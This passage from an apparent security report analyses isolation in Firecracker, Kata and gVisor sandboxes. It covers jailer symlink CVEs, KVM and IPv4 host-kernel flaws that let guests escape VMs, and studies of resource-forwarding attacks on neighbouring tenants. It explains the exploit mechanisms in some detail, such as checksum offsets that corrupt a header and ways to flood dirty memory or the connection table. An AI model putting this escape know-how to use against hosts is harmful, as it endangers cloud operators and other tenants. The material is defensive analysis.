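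Finally, the jailer gives an unprivileged account ownership of the jail's root directory and the two device files inside it. It then switches to that account and replaces itself with Firecracker, so no privileged jailer process remains for the guest to attack.

### What remains after a takeover of the VMM

According to the maintainers' notice about the 2019 overflow, an attacker who compromised Firecracker from a guest on a host with their recommended setup would be an unprivileged user with no view of the host's files, processes or normal network. Firecracker's seccomp filter would limit the attacker's system calls, and cgroups would limit which processor cores they could use.

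Several of these protections depend on the operator. The jailer joins a separate network namespace or creates a separate process namespace only when the operator passes the corresponding option, and the operator must choose any processor limits. An operator who passes only the required options therefore gets less protection than the maintainers described.

The attacker would also keep the access that Firecracker needs to run the microVM. They could use the microVM's disk file and network interface without Firecracker's usual checks and rate limits, send commands directly to KVM, and make any system call that the filter allows. They would need a further bug in the host kernel to reach the host's files or another tenant.

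The filter may be weaker than it looks. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) points out that the filter permits io_uring, which gVisor's Sentry does not offer. A process can submit many kinds of request through io_uring, and the host kernel carries them out without the individual system calls that the filter would inspect, so a file operation that the filter forbids can still go through.

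Firecracker needs io_uring only for a faster way of reading disk files, which its developers still class as a preview after four years. Operators who do not use this feature gain nothing from the io_uring exception. Firecracker also uses a separate Linux mechanism for restricting io_uring. antiTree expects it to be ineffective against file operations of this kind but had not examined it closely, so that part of the criticism remains open. The jail's other limits still apply. The process is confined to an almost empty directory tree and runs under an account that owns nothing outside it, so a forbidden file operation does little damage.

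### Links in the jail directory

The jailer writes into a directory as root, so anyone else who can prepare that directory can redirect the writes with a symbolic link. The Kata runtime had the same weakness in 2020 when it mounted container files.

CVE-2026-1386, which AWS disclosed in January 2026, involved the step that copies the Firecracker program into the jail. The jailer was supposed to create a new directory for each microVM, since each should have a unique identifier, but it continued without an error if the directory already existed. GCVE's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes how a link in such a directory could make the jailer overwrite any file on the host during the copy. Since the jailer copies the Firecracker program, the attacker could apparently choose which file to overwrite but not its new contents, which is enough to disable a host but makes it difficult to take over.

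Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1386* explains that the attacker needed an account on the host and write access to jail directories that existed before the jailer started. The jailer also had to run as root, as it normally does. Code inside a guest has no such account, so the flaw was not an escape. It mattered mostly on hosts where several people or services had accounts and had been given write access to the jail directories.

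A guest could conceivably have used the flaw as the last step of a longer attack. The jailer gives the VMM's account ownership of the jail directory, so an attacker who had taken over Firecracker might have left a link there for the next start. This would have worked only if the operator reused the directory, contrary to the documentation, and the attacker could create a link despite the seccomp filter. Nobody has reported such an attack.

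AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) states that the company's own services were safe because they restrict access to the host and to the jailer's folder. AWS recommended the same restriction to operators who could not upgrade. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation seven minutes after the CVE was published, so its entry is weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaw.

Some months later, the developers fixed a similar flaw with pull request 5956. The flaw affected only arm64 processors, where the jailer copies information about the processor and its caches into files in the jail. antiTree explains that the jailer wrote a value to a file and then separately gave ownership of the file to the VMM's unprivileged account. Both operations followed links, and neither checked that it was acting on the intended file.

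An attacker who placed a link there at the right time could have made the jailer write to a host file and change its owner. The change of owner is potentially worse than the overwriting in CVE-2026-1386, because a file's owner can normally change its contents. To exploit this, the attacker would need to act on the host under the VMM's account. A compromised Firecracker process runs under that account but cannot access the host's file tree from inside its jail. The most likely attacker is again someone with an account on the host and access to the jail directory, and antiTree found no way to break out of a guest with this flaw.

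### Device bugs and code execution on the host

Nobody has publicly shown a Firecracker device bug that gave code execution on the host by itself. The 2019 overflow came closest to a real test, but Palmiotti's team could not use it to control the VMM. CVE-2026-5747 might allow code execution, but only with the additional preconditions that AWS mentions, and nobody has demonstrated this publicly. If the operator used the jailer, an attacker who exploited either flaw would still have started inside the jail.

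AWS and NVD both say CVE-2026-5747 could allow code execution "on the host". The phrase is accurate because the VMM is a host process, but readers may mistake control of a jailed VMM for control of the machine.

There is still little evidence for the strength of Firecracker's devices. One outside team has described a serious attempt to exploit a known overflow in a release that is now years old. The outcome depended on unknown guard pages. An attacker can also try to bypass the devices' code in the VMM, and the 2026 breakout from Firecracker went through the host's network code.

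## Host kernel flaws that cross the virtual machine boundary

The researchers who broke out of Firecracker in November 2026 used a bug in the host's Linux kernel, not in Firecracker. A guest has its own kernel and cannot make system calls to the host's, but the host kernel still processes data from the guest when it runs the virtual machine and carries its network packets. If the code that handles this data has a bug, an attacker can go straight from the guest into the host kernel. The jailer and the VMM's seccomp filter then give little protection, because the host kernel enforces them.

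Four flaws that could give a guest root on the host became public between June and October 2026.

| Flaw | Host code at fault | What the attacker needs | What researchers have shown | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape, CVE-2026-46316 | KVM's interrupt handling on arm64 | Kernel rights in the guest | Host root, with help from a program on the host | June 2026 |
| Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 | KVM's memory handling on x86 | Kernel rights in the guest and nested virtualization | Host crash, plus an unreleased exploit | July 2026 |
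| Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561 | KVM's memory handling on x86 | The same, with a further condition on Intel | Host root on an emulated machine, with help from a program on the host | July 2026 |
| PwnEscape, CVE-2026-99999 | IPv4 network code | Control of a guest with a network card | Reading host memory in production, host crash and host root in a lab | By October 2026 |

### What the host kernel does for a guest

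KVM handles events that happen too often to send to the VMM, many of which involve memory. When a guest touches a page that has no entry yet in the second address table, the processor stops the guest, and KVM finds a page of host memory and fills in the entry. KVM can also emulate the interrupt controller, the component that signals a processor core when a device needs attention.

KVM handles these events in the kernel because passing each one to the VMM and back would slow the guest down. This code runs with full kernel privileges, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can gain control of the whole machine, rather than the single host process they would control after exploiting QEMU.

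For years, the published escapes from KVM guests relied on QEMU or similar programs. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, published what seems to have been the first account of an escape that did not. The flaw, CVE-2021-29657, had been exploitable for only about five months when Wilhelm found it, so most installations never had it. By contrast, three of the four flaws from 2026 had been in Linux for at least six years.

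A Firecracker guest sends each network packet by putting it in a virtio queue. The Firecracker process copies the packet to a tap device, a virtual network card on the host that programs can write to. The host kernel then treats the packet much like one that arrived over a cable. It reads the headers, applies firewall rules and decides where to send the packet. QEMU can instead let vhost-net, a part of the host kernel, move packets to and from the queue. This is faster, but it gives the guest more kernel code to attack.

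A report to Openwall's security mailing list (2026) describes a flaw on this second route that could let a guest crash the host by sending a malformed packet through vhost-net to certain tap devices. Kernel developers had already fixed the same mistake in one path through the tap code (CVE-2022-50073) but missed a second path. Firecracker moves packets in its own process and does not use vhost-net. Kata with QEMU normally does, so its operators have more reason to check for the fix. The crash would stop every tenant's sandbox on the machine, but it is an isolation weakness rather than an escape.

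### ITScape: an interrupt record freed too early

The security researcher Hyunwoo Kim found all three of the KVM flaws. ITScape, the earliest, affects only arm64 hosts.

Many modern devices signal an interrupt by writing a short message to a special address. On arm64, the Interrupt Translation Service (ITS) looks up each message in a table to find which interrupt it stands for and which core should receive it. KVM emulates the ITS for its guests and keeps a record of each interrupt, with a reference count, in host memory.

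A guest could make two operations overlap so that KVM dropped the same reference twice. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-46316*, KVM then freed the record while an entry in the translation table still pointed to it. Justicz's gVisor bug also made a reference count fall too far, but it affected memory belonging to programs in one sandbox, whereas this memory belongs to the host kernel. An attacker who controls what replaces the record can influence what the kernel does next. The attacker triggers both operations, so there is no need to wait for the right moment on the host.

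Kim's *ITScape* reports that the faulty code was present from 25 April 2024 until it was fixed on 5 June 2026. An attacker needs kernel privileges in the guest, because an ordinary program there cannot address the interrupt controller.

Kim's public demonstration makes the host kernel create a file owned by root. It is built on one of Linux's own test programs, which runs on the host, creates a guest and prepares part of the attack from outside the guest. An attacker in a rented virtual machine would have to do everything from inside it. Kim writes that a version for real systems exists but will not be released. The public demonstration therefore shows that the bug can lead to root access on the host, but outsiders cannot check whether an attacker can get that access from the guest alone.

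### Januscape: a page with the right number and the wrong role

Januscape is a flaw in KVM's code for nested virtualization, where a guest runs virtual machines of its own. Nested virtualization needs one more address translation than processors can do.

In an ordinary guest, the processor translates each address twice, first through the guest's page tables and then through the host's second table. With nesting, the guest keeps a second table for its inner guest, which makes three. KVM therefore has to combine two of the tables in software, as Corgea, a security vendor, explains.

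If the guest's table maps page 7 of the inner guest to page 1,200 of guest memory, and the host's table maps page 1,200 to page 88,000 of host memory, KVM looks up both and writes one entry that maps page 7 directly to page 88,000. It stores such entries in shadow pages, which the processor uses in place of the guest's own table.

The guest may change its page table at any time, so KVM must keep the shadow pages up to date. Building a shadow page takes time, so KVM reuses an existing one if it fits. KVM identifies each shadow page by the number of the guest page it stands for and by its role. The role includes the page's level in the tree of tables, the access it permits, and whether it mirrors a table that the guest wrote or only divides a large block of memory into smaller pieces.

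KVM can't identify the right shadow page from the guest page's number alone, because a guest can use the same page in different ways. Page 1,024 might hold a table at one time and be the start of a large block of data at another, and KVM needs a different shadow page for each use.

In one place, KVM compared only the number. If the guest changed its tables in a way that altered the role but not the number, KVM kept using the old shadow page. Its records of which tables pointed to which pages were then wrong, and it could free a shadow page that was still in use. This is especially dangerous because shadow pages determine which host memory a guest can reach.

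The fix adds one line. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, KVM now reuses a shadow page only if both the number and the role match. Corgea traces the faulty code to Linux 2.6.36, released in 2010, and lists 7.1.3 among the fixed releases.

The program that Kim published with Januscape only crashes the host, but there is good evidence that a full exploit exists. According to Linux Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*, Kim says that Januscape was the basis of an exploit in kvmCTF, a programme in which Google pays researchers who break out of a KVM guest on one of its machines. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid $250,000. Google's published price list for kvmCTF reserves that amount for a full escape and offers far less for a crash. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability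 CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, written for Ubuntu users, says only that "some reports claim" a full exploit exists.

Kim's findings became public on 6 July 2026, and five days later Arnold still listed the fix as pending for every Ubuntu release. Until the fix arrived, operators could block the attack by turning off nested virtualization on the host, but this breaks any guest that runs virtual machines.

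### Zapscape: a root page freed with its branches

A month later, Kim published a second flaw in the same part of KVM. The shadow pages form a tree in which the root page leads to lower tables, which lead to memory. KVM limits how many shadow pages it keeps, and when it needs to free some, it can remove a page together with everything beneath it.

One shadow page could be both a lower table in one tree and the root of another. KVM marks roots that are in use to avoid freeing them, but the code that removed lower tables did not check for this mark, so it could free a root that the processor was still using.

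Kim's *Zapscape* gives the affected period as 8 July 2020 to 21 July 2026. As with Januscape, the attacker needs kernel privileges in a guest with nested virtualization. On Intel processors, the host must also offer the guest both four-level and five-level address tables. Older Intel processors do not support five-level tables, so hosts that use them would not meet this condition.

This time Kim released a complete exploit that, according to The Hacker News (2026), can run commands on the host as root. It targeted Linux 7.1.3, the version that fixed Januscape, so an operator who installed that release and turned nested virtualization back on was still exposed.

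The exploit ran on an AMD processor that QEMU emulated in software, which makes it easy to repeat and inspect. To use it against a real cloud, an attacker would have to move part of it into a guest kernel module and adapt it to the host's kernel, which Kim considers "not a difficult task". Like the ITScape demonstration, the exploit starts from a program on the host that creates the guest, so it does not prove that an attacker could carry out the whole attack from inside a rented virtual machine.

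### Which Firecracker and Kata guests meet the conditions

All three KVM flaws require kernel rights in the guest. A service that gives its customers root in a Firecracker microVM has already largely given them these rights. In Kata, an attacker who starts in a container must first take over the guest, for example through the guest-disk flaw of 2026. Kim also mentions Dirty Frag, a Linux bug that gives an ordinary user root.

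Guest root may not be quite enough, since Arnold describes an attacker who can load a module into the guest kernel or supply a new kernel. Operators can make this harder by building guest kernels without module support, though an attacker with guest root might still get into the guest kernel through a bug in it.

Firecracker and Kata don't need nested virtualization inside the guest, but their default guests may still have it. Whether they do depends on an option in the host's KVM module and on the processor features that the VMM exposes to the guest. Current Linux kernels turn the option on by default, though Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* notes that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 leaves it off.

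Firecracker gives a guest roughly the processor features that the host's KVM supports, unless the operator applies a template that hides some of them. Kata with QEMU normally passes through the host's processor model. A default guest may therefore have nested virtualization if the host has it enabled. Operators can rule this out by disabling nested virtualization on the host. This overrides any VMM setting, and few sandbox customers would notice the change.

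If the host is itself a rented virtual machine, the cloud provider has to enable nested virtualization on it, because Firecracker and Kata both need KVM. An attacker in a sandbox would have to escape to the rented machine and gain kernel privileges there before they could use Januscape or Zapscape on the provider's hardware. A customer who rents such a machine directly has those privileges from the start, and is the more serious threat to the provider.

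ITScape does not involve nesting, but it requires an ITS in the guest, and KVM emulates one only if the VMM configures one. PCI devices deliver their interrupts through the ITS, so a Kata guest with QEMU on arm64 will usually have one. Firecracker's default MMIO devices do not need it. *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) uses ITScape to argue for minimal runtimes. The argument holds only if the VMM omits the ITS, rather than creating one that no device uses. Operators of arm64 hosts can check this in their own guests.

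The KVM flaws could also help an attacker who has already taken over a VMM. Kim points out that any host account with access to the KVM device file can use Januscape or Zapscape to become root, and that this is easier than attacking from a guest because the attacker can give KVM commands directly. Red Hat's system gives every account this access. Ubuntu limits it to root and one group, according to Arnold.

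Every Firecracker jail contains this device file, so an attacker who controls a jailed Firecracker process might use one of these flaws to escape it, if the seccomp filter permits the necessary commands. Turning off nested virtualization on the host would also prevent this.

### PwnEscape: a header changed after the check

PwnEscape is a flaw in the host's IPv4 code that comes from a shortcut for computing checksums. Exploiting it requires neither nested virtualization nor a bug in KVM.

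A TCP packet carries a checksum, a 16-bit number that lets the receiver detect damage. Computing it takes time, so Linux often defers it so that the network card can do it. A guest can also leave the work to the host. The guest sends each packet with a short virtio header that specifies where the checksummed data starts and how far beyond that point to write the result.

In a typical packet, the Ethernet header takes 14 bytes and the IPv4 header 20, so the TCP header begins at byte 34, counting from zero. The TCP checksum is 16 bytes further on. The guest supplies the offsets 34 and 16, and the host computes the checksum and writes it at bytes 50 and 51.

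Yibelo observes in *PwnEscape* that these numbers describe the packet and also determine where the host kernel writes the checksum. The kernel did not make sure that this location was outside the IPv4 header. A guest could therefore make it write the checksum over a header it had already read and acted on, according to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026).

One field in that header gives the header's length in units of four bytes. In Yibelo's example, the stray checksum changed this field from 5 to 15. The header was still 20 bytes long, but the code that splits large packets into fragments now treated it as 60 bytes, including 40 bytes of other data.

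The queue flaw in Firecracker, CVE-2026-5747, was similar in that the VMM checked a value that the guest later changed. In the host kernel flaw, however, the kernel changes its own data on the guest's instructions, so copying the packet into private memory before checking it would not have helped.

The kernel also cannot easily check the guest's positions when the packet arrives, because they are measured from the start of the whole frame and the kernel removes the outer headers as it processes the packet. Yibelo explains that a position can be far enough into the original frame to look harmless and still fall inside the IPv4 header once the kernel has found where that header begins.

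AlmaLinux traces the flaw to virtio header support that Linux added for tap devices in 2008, and to a similar feature added in 2010 for packet sockets, which let a host program send complete frames. The 2008 addition probably made sense when the programs writing to tap devices were trusted parts of the host, but a VMM passes on numbers that come from a guest.

Firecracker could have prevented the attack by checking the positions before passing the packet on, or by computing the checksum itself. Its seccomp filter could not have blocked the attack, because Firecracker normally writes packets to the tap device and the filter cannot inspect their contents.

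### What happened in production and what happened in the lab

Paulos Yibelo's team at the security company pwn.ai found the flaw within three days during Vercel's challenge, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the code analysis. The team had earlier studied KVM's shadow pages for kvmCTF, and this time it looked for guest-controlled data elsewhere in the host kernel.

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the team showed only the memory leak on Vercel's production service. Each packet from a Firecracker guest could return about 32 bytes of host memory, and the guest could send an unlimited number of packets. Vercel confirmed this.

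At that rate, a guest needs 32,768 packets to read one mebibyte, which is little traffic for a network card. However, this kind of leak usually returns whatever is next to the packet in memory, so even a large amount of leaked data may contain nothing valuable. According to Vercel, nobody in the challenge showed that they had read a customer's files, secrets or application data. The leak is still an escape as defined here, because code in a sandbox read host memory.

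The researchers got their more damaging results on their own machines, which they had configured to match Vercel's. Two packets crashed a host and every sandbox on it. The team also gained root on one of these test hosts, but Yibelo stressed that this was not a claim about any company's production systems.

In November 2026, the team published a second part. Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* reports gaining root on the host from inside a Firecracker microVM, which kept running afterwards. The team again used a machine it controlled. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* covered the escape as a demonstration that a host kernel bug can undermine layered sandboxes.

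The same flaw leaked memory in production and gave root in the lab, where the hosts ran the same kind of software. The difference between the two results matters more for the record of actual incidents than for the danger to operators. Differences between kernel versions and settings can stop an exploit that depends on memory layout, but an attacker with time can often adapt it. Yibelo's team found no unusual weakness in Vercel's host kernel, and Vercel warned other providers before the disclosure.

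The kernel developers rate PwnEscape's severity 9.3 out of 10 and describe the attack as local, because the attacker must already have code in a guest. The Hacker News reported no known attacks in October.

### Why the fix is partial

Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the fix, which adds the same check at five places in the network code. Before the kernel completes a postponed checksum, it now verifies that the start position lies beyond the IPv4 header.

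Tsirkin calls the patch "a defence in depth measure" and points to a fuller check on packets as they enter the kernel. The patch protects the five places that complete a checksum in IPv4 code, but packets with bad positions can still enter. Any other kernel code that relies on these positions, including code added later, needs its own check. A check on entry would cover all of this code, but it would have to work out where every header begins before the kernel has processed the outer ones.

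Yibelo believes that PwnEscape is the first of a new class of attacks, in which postponed checksums alter other fields that the kernel has already checked. Even if that prediction is wrong, there is reason for caution. The tap flaw that Openwall published in August existed because an earlier fix had covered one path and missed another.

AlmaLinux had patched kernels ready for testing by 16 October 2026, and all three of its supported versions needed them. Installing a new kernel usually means restarting the host, which requires stopping or moving every guest on it. Kim advises operators to plan for this as a routine task because more KVM flaws are likely.

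### How far the case for gVisor extends

gVisor's developers have long argued that a sandbox is safer if its programs cannot reach the host kernel's more complicated features. Their main example is CVE-2020-14386, a flaw in Linux's packet sockets. The kernel added up several lengths, one of which a program could choose, and stored the sum in a 16-bit variable. A large sum wrapped round to a small number, and the kernel then wrote a few bytes outside the intended buffer. A program could use this to become root.

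An attacker needed permission to open packet sockets, which Docker and Kubernetes gave containers by default. A program in a namespace container could then attack the host kernel directly. In gVisor, the Sentry handles packet sockets with its own Go code, which did not contain the mistake. Even an attacker who had taken over the Sentry could not have opened a new packet socket on the host, because the seccomp filter forbids it.

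This is a good argument against namespace containers, but not for choosing gVisor over virtual machines. In a Firecracker or Kata guest, the program would have opened its packet socket in the guest kernel. The attacker would have gained root in the guest but still had to escape the virtual machine.

gVisor is less exposed to the three KVM flaws. In its default mode, it starts no virtual machine, so a sandboxed program has no emulated ITS or nested page tables to attack. An optional mode uses KVM to intercept system calls, but sandboxed programs have no kernel rights in that mode either, so an attacker would have to take over the Sentry before trying any of these flaws. The Sentry's access to KVM might then help them reach the host, much as KVM access might help an attacker who controls a jailed Firecracker process.

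gVisor may well use the faulty code behind PwnEscape. Its network stack normally exchanges packets with the host through a packet socket that runsc opens before the sandboxed program starts. The stack can leave checksums for the host to complete, using the same kind of virtio header as a virtual machine. This resembles the 2010 feature that AlmaLinux names as one of the flaw's two origins.

In a virtual machine, an attacker with guest root can choose the positions by writing the virtio header directly. In gVisor, the Sentry computes them from packets it has built itself, and the sandboxed program cannot set them. As long as the Sentry computes them correctly, the host never receives a position inside the IPv4 header.

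A compromised Sentry could send any positions. The filter would not stop it because the Sentry has to write to that socket in normal use. PwnEscape could then be the second bug that a full escape from gVisor requires. This conclusion is based on gVisor's design, not on a test. PwnEscape is less alarming for gVisor operators than for Firecracker or Kata operators, but they should install the kernel fix too.

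## Attacks that use operations the sandbox passes on to the host

PwnEscape depended on a bug in the host's network code. A sandbox can also harm its neighbours when the host's code works as intended, because the host writes every sandbox's files to disk, carries its packets and, for a virtual machine, runs some of its timers. A cgroup's limits cover only the processes and threads inside it, so a customer can use more than their share when the host does this work outside the sandbox's cgroup.

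Ordinary containers have the same problem. In *Houdini's Escape*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2019) found that a Docker container could use up to 200 times its processor limit and cut the performance of some programs in neighbouring containers by 95%. In *Attacks are Forwarded*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2023) showed that a virtual machine does not prevent all of these attacks. They call the weakness operation forwarding. In most of their attacks, the neighbour loses speed or network access but no data, so these are isolation weaknesses, not escapes.

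### Eight attacks through three layers

Xiao and colleagues, who work at two Chinese universities and at Tencent, divided the host's side of Kata and Firecracker into three layers:

- programs that manage containers and their files, such as virtiofsd and firecracker-containerd, a separate project that lets containerd start containers in Firecracker
- the VMM
- the host kernel, including KVM and vhost-net, the kernel component that can move a guest's packets

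To find out what passes through these layers, the researchers ran a standard set of Linux system-call tests inside a container and recorded which calls virtiofsd and the VMM made on the host. They found 25 such paths through virtiofsd alone. They also used a script to search the source code for host calls that management requests could trigger. They then checked all the paths by hand for missing permission checks or rate limits, and built eight attacks from what they found.

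The researchers tested the attacks on a desktop PC with 8 GB of memory and on rented servers with 192 GB, using Firecracker at AWS and Kata with QEMU at Alibaba Cloud. They rented whole physical machines to avoid affecting other customers. The results therefore apply to the open-source software on cloud hardware. Services such as AWS Lambda may set limits that the test servers lacked.

The table gives the six attacks on shared resources, with the smallest number of attacking sandboxes for which the team reports the effect.

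| Shared resource | System | Who does the work on the host | Attacking sandboxes | Effect on the PC | Effect on the rented server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for unsaved file data | Kata | virtiofsd | 1 on the PC, 2 on the server | Neighbour writes 93.4% slower | 94.6% slower |
| Memory for unsaved file data | Firecracker | VMM | 1 on the PC, 2 on the server | Neighbour writes 86.7% slower | 70.0% slower |
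| Connection table | Kata | vhost-net | 10 | Neighbour loses 55% of packets | 45% of packets |
| Connection table | Firecracker | VMM | 10 | Neighbour loses 60% of packets | 50% of packets |
| Processor time for network traffic | Kata | vhost-net | 2 | Processor use roughly doubles | The same |
| Processor time for timers | Firecracker | KVM | 10 | Neighbour computes 75% slower | Not given separately |

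The other two attacks exploited missing checks on files. One used CVE-2022-0358, which let virtiofsd create files with the wrong group. The developers fixed it by removing the virtiofsd process from the host's root group.

The other weakness was in firecracker-containerd, which runs as root and did not check a path that a user supplied when creating a microVM. The user could make firecracker-containerd change the owner of any host directory or empty any host file, and emptying an essential system file stopped the host from starting programs. The attacker needed permission to send management requests, so code inside a guest could not carry out the attack. The test also required a special configuration, and the team had to edit the project's source code to activate some of its features. Operators who never let customers choose host paths were in little danger.

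### How one customer's writes slow down another's

To save time, Linux keeps newly written data in memory, where it is called dirty, and lets programs continue before the data is written to disk. Too much dirty data would be a problem in a power cut or a memory shortage, so the kernel has a threshold for the whole machine. Once dirty data reaches that threshold, programs that write have to wait for the disk.

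In Kata, an attacker can use up this allowance as follows:

1. A program in the attacker's sandbox keeps writing large files to the shared directory.
2. The guest kernel sends each write to virtiofsd through the virtio queue.
3. virtiofsd writes the data to a file on the host, and the host kernel keeps it in the host's memory as dirty data.
4. The attacker writes faster than the disk can save, so the dirty data grows until it reaches the threshold.
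5. The host kernel makes every writer wait, including the virtiofsd process that serves the neighbour.

The Alibaba server had a threshold of 20%, or about 38 GB of its 192 GB, which two attacking sandboxes could reach. Using ten raised the neighbour's loss from 94.6% to 98.5%. At a loss of 94.6%, a file copy that normally took the neighbour 4 seconds would take about 74 seconds.

In a default Kata installation, the memory limit on the attacker's pod does not cover virtiofsd. According to Kata Containers' *Host cgroup management*, the runtime places only the threads that execute guest code in the pod's cgroup. It puts everything else in a separate cgroup, which has no limits unless the operator sets them. The developers did this because Kubernetes may have sized the pod's cgroup for the customer's programs alone, and the VMM could run out of memory if it shared that cgroup. They knew about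 the missing limit. In *Performance isolation*, a thread on the Kata developers' mailing list, Eric counts virtiofsd, the VMM and its input and output threads as overhead, and points to an existing issue about limiting it.

In Firecracker, the VMM writes the data to the disk's backing file, so a memory limit on the Firecracker process should count that data, which would make the attack harder. Xiao and colleagues assume in their threat model that the host uses cgroups to limit each microVM, but they do not list the limits they set. Their Firecracker figures may therefore overstate the danger on a host with tight memory limits.

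The attack was also measured on a task it affects strongly. The neighbour was writing one large file, which normally goes into memory at high speed, and the attack removed that speed advantage. A program that mostly computes, or reads data already in memory, would slow down much less.

Saving the data also uses processor time. SUSE's *Virtualization Guide* warns that heavy disk use in a guest can start kernel threads on processor cores the operator has reserved for other work. Cgroup settings cannot keep some of these threads off those cores, but a separate kernel setting can.

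### Filling the connection table

The host's firewall keeps a table of current network connections so that it can match each packet to its connection. All sandboxes on the host share this table, which has a maximum number of entries. When the table is full, the host drops packets and new connections fail.

In the Firecracker tests, ten sandboxes that repeatedly opened short connections to each other filled the table within a minute. A neighbour's web server then became unreachable. Adding more attacking sandboxes made little difference.

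The attack needs little bandwidth. Ten sandboxes can fill a table of 262,144 entries, a common size on servers, in one minute if each opens about 440 connections a second. An empty TCP connection takes less than a kilobyte of packets, so each sandbox would send well under a megabyte a second. Limits on memory and processor time do not prevent this, because cgroups do not limit how many table entries a sandbox uses.

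### Kernel threads outside the limits

KVM can emulate the programmable interval timer (PIT), an old PC clock chip that generates regular interrupts. Each virtual machine with this timer has a host kernel thread that delivers the interrupts. A guest can request interrupts so often that the thread uses a lot of processor time, even though KVM enforces a minimum interval. The thread belongs to the host's root cgroup, so this time doesn't count towards the guest's limit.

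One attacking Firecracker sandbox slowed a neighbour's computing by 3.3%, ten slowed it by 75.0%, and twenty by 86.6%. Xiao and colleagues report that the threads used 68% of the host's processor time, but do not say on which machine. If the figure refers to the whole host, it almost certainly comes from the PC rather than the AWS server. The server had 48 virtual processors, and twenty threads, each running on one processor at a time, could use at most 42% of them. The danger to a large server is therefore smaller than the 86.6% slowdown suggests, unless an attacker can place dozens of sandboxes on it.

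In January 2022, Xiao proposed a kernel patch that would put the timer thread in the same cgroup as the VMM. A reviewer agreed that the thread was outside that cgroup but asked for changes to the code. The 2023 paper still lists the patch as pending. Red Hat's *delays injecting PIT timer interrupt with OpenShift* (2023) proposes manually moving the thread into the virtual machine's cgroup to reduce timer delays. According to Xiao and colleagues, the attack does not work on QEMU, which uses a different timer.

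According to the paper, vhost-net threads also run in the root cgroup, but Xiao's patch describes them as inheriting the cgroup of the process that created them. In a default Kata installation, the vhost-net thread may run without limits either way, because the VMM is in the cgroup without limits and the thread would inherit that cgroup.

Linux has since made the inheritance more thorough. Christie (2023), in *vhost*, changed these threads so that they count as part of the process that owns the device and automatically inherit its cgroup and other limits. This caused problems for some older programs, and Lu (2025) proposed restoring the previous kind of thread as an option. Operators who enable that option should check which cgroup the threads are in.

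### What the developers answered and what limits prevent

The Kata, Firecracker and virtiofsd developers confirmed all eight attacks. By the time the paper appeared in August 2023, they had patched the two file flaws and the connection-table attack on Firecracker. For the other five, they suggested ways for operators to reduce the risk. Only the virtiofsd flaw received a CVE number, so a list of CVEs would omit nearly all of these attacks.

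Kata operators can close much of the accounting gap with the sandbox_cgroup_only setting, which puts the runtime, the VMM and its threads into the pod's cgroup. They then have to reserve enough memory and processor time for these processes, or the customer's programs may slow down or the VMM may run out of memory. Kubernetes has supported such reservations since version 1.16. Operators can instead limit the separate overhead group, but all the sandboxes on the host share that group.

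Cloud companies differ in which host work they count toward a pod's processor limit. Microsoft tells customers of its Kata-based service that the processor use of Kata's host components is not limited. On Red Hat's OpenShift, a pod's processor limit also covers the vhost-net threads, and Red Hat gives this as one reason sandboxed pods have slower networking.

Rate limiters restrict the work before it reaches the host. Firecracker can give each disk and network card a budget of bytes and operations that refills at a fixed rate, and requests wait when the budget runs out. Cloud Hypervisor has a limiter based on Firecracker's. Its *I/O Throttling* describes the limiter as covering virtual disks and network cards, so it would not slow writes that go through virtiofsd.

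A write limit for each sandbox must also account for the number of sandboxes sharing the disk. If ten attackers are each allowed to write 100 MB a second to a disk that can save 500 MB a second, dirty data grows by at least 500 MB a second and reaches a 38 GB threshold within 76 seconds. To rule out the attack, the limits of all sandboxes must add up to no more than the disk's write speed, but an operator who expects most customers to be idle will be reluctant to set them that low.

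Xiao and colleagues also suggest using network cards that can serve each guest directly, without the host's network code. This avoids the connection table but requires cards that support it. Turning off the emulated PIT or vhost-net prevents the attack that uses it.

A guest can also use the host's storage through logs. Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* warns that a guest can produce unlimited output on its serial console and can influence how much Firecracker writes to its log. Operators are responsible for storing both somewhere with a fixed maximum size. A guest can turn the console back on if it is disabled at boot, so the size limit is still needed.

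### Later work, and gVisor

In August 2026, *Enjoy the Free Lunch, Someone Paid for Us*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues, showed that such attacks could be used to avoid payment as well as to slow neighbours. A program can make a file's contents appear as part of its memory. On both Kata and Firecracker, the team found ways to use such files as extra memory that the host did not count towards the sandbox's usage. They also found file locations where a sandbox could fill the host's disk without the host detecting it.

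Wang and colleagues' combined attack works with ordinary programs because a small library redirects the programs' memory requests to the uncounted files. They confirmed that it was feasible on containers at AWS, Azure and Alibaba Cloud. They estimate, using a model of the companies' billing, that an attacker would pay about 42% of the proper price on either system. Another customer on the same host could lose up to 57.1% of its memory bandwidth and 67.06% of its disk throughput. The billing attack may be more likely in practice, since a dishonest customer profits from it directly and does not need to share a host with a particular victim.

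*Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) describes similar attacks on WebAssembly runtimes, which isolate programs compiled to a portable instruction format. Some of these runtimes do not effectively limit processor, disk or memory use, so an attacker does not need to get around the accounting.

Nobody seems to have published results from trying the 2023 attacks on gVisor. In its default mode, gVisor uses neither an emulated PIT nor vhost-net, so the two attacks that rely on them would not work. The attacks on dirty memory and the connection table are more plausible. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) points out that gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host, so data that a sandbox writes to them can build up in the host's memory. The host may also record the sandbox's connections in its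 connection table when it carries the sandbox's packets.

The possible harm depends on whether the operator's memory limit covers the Sentry and the Gofer, and on the host's firewall rules. gVisor's documentation describes an optional limit on the rate of outgoing traffic, but the connection-table attack needs so little traffic that operators would also have to cap the number of connections each sandbox can open.

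## Leaks through shared processors

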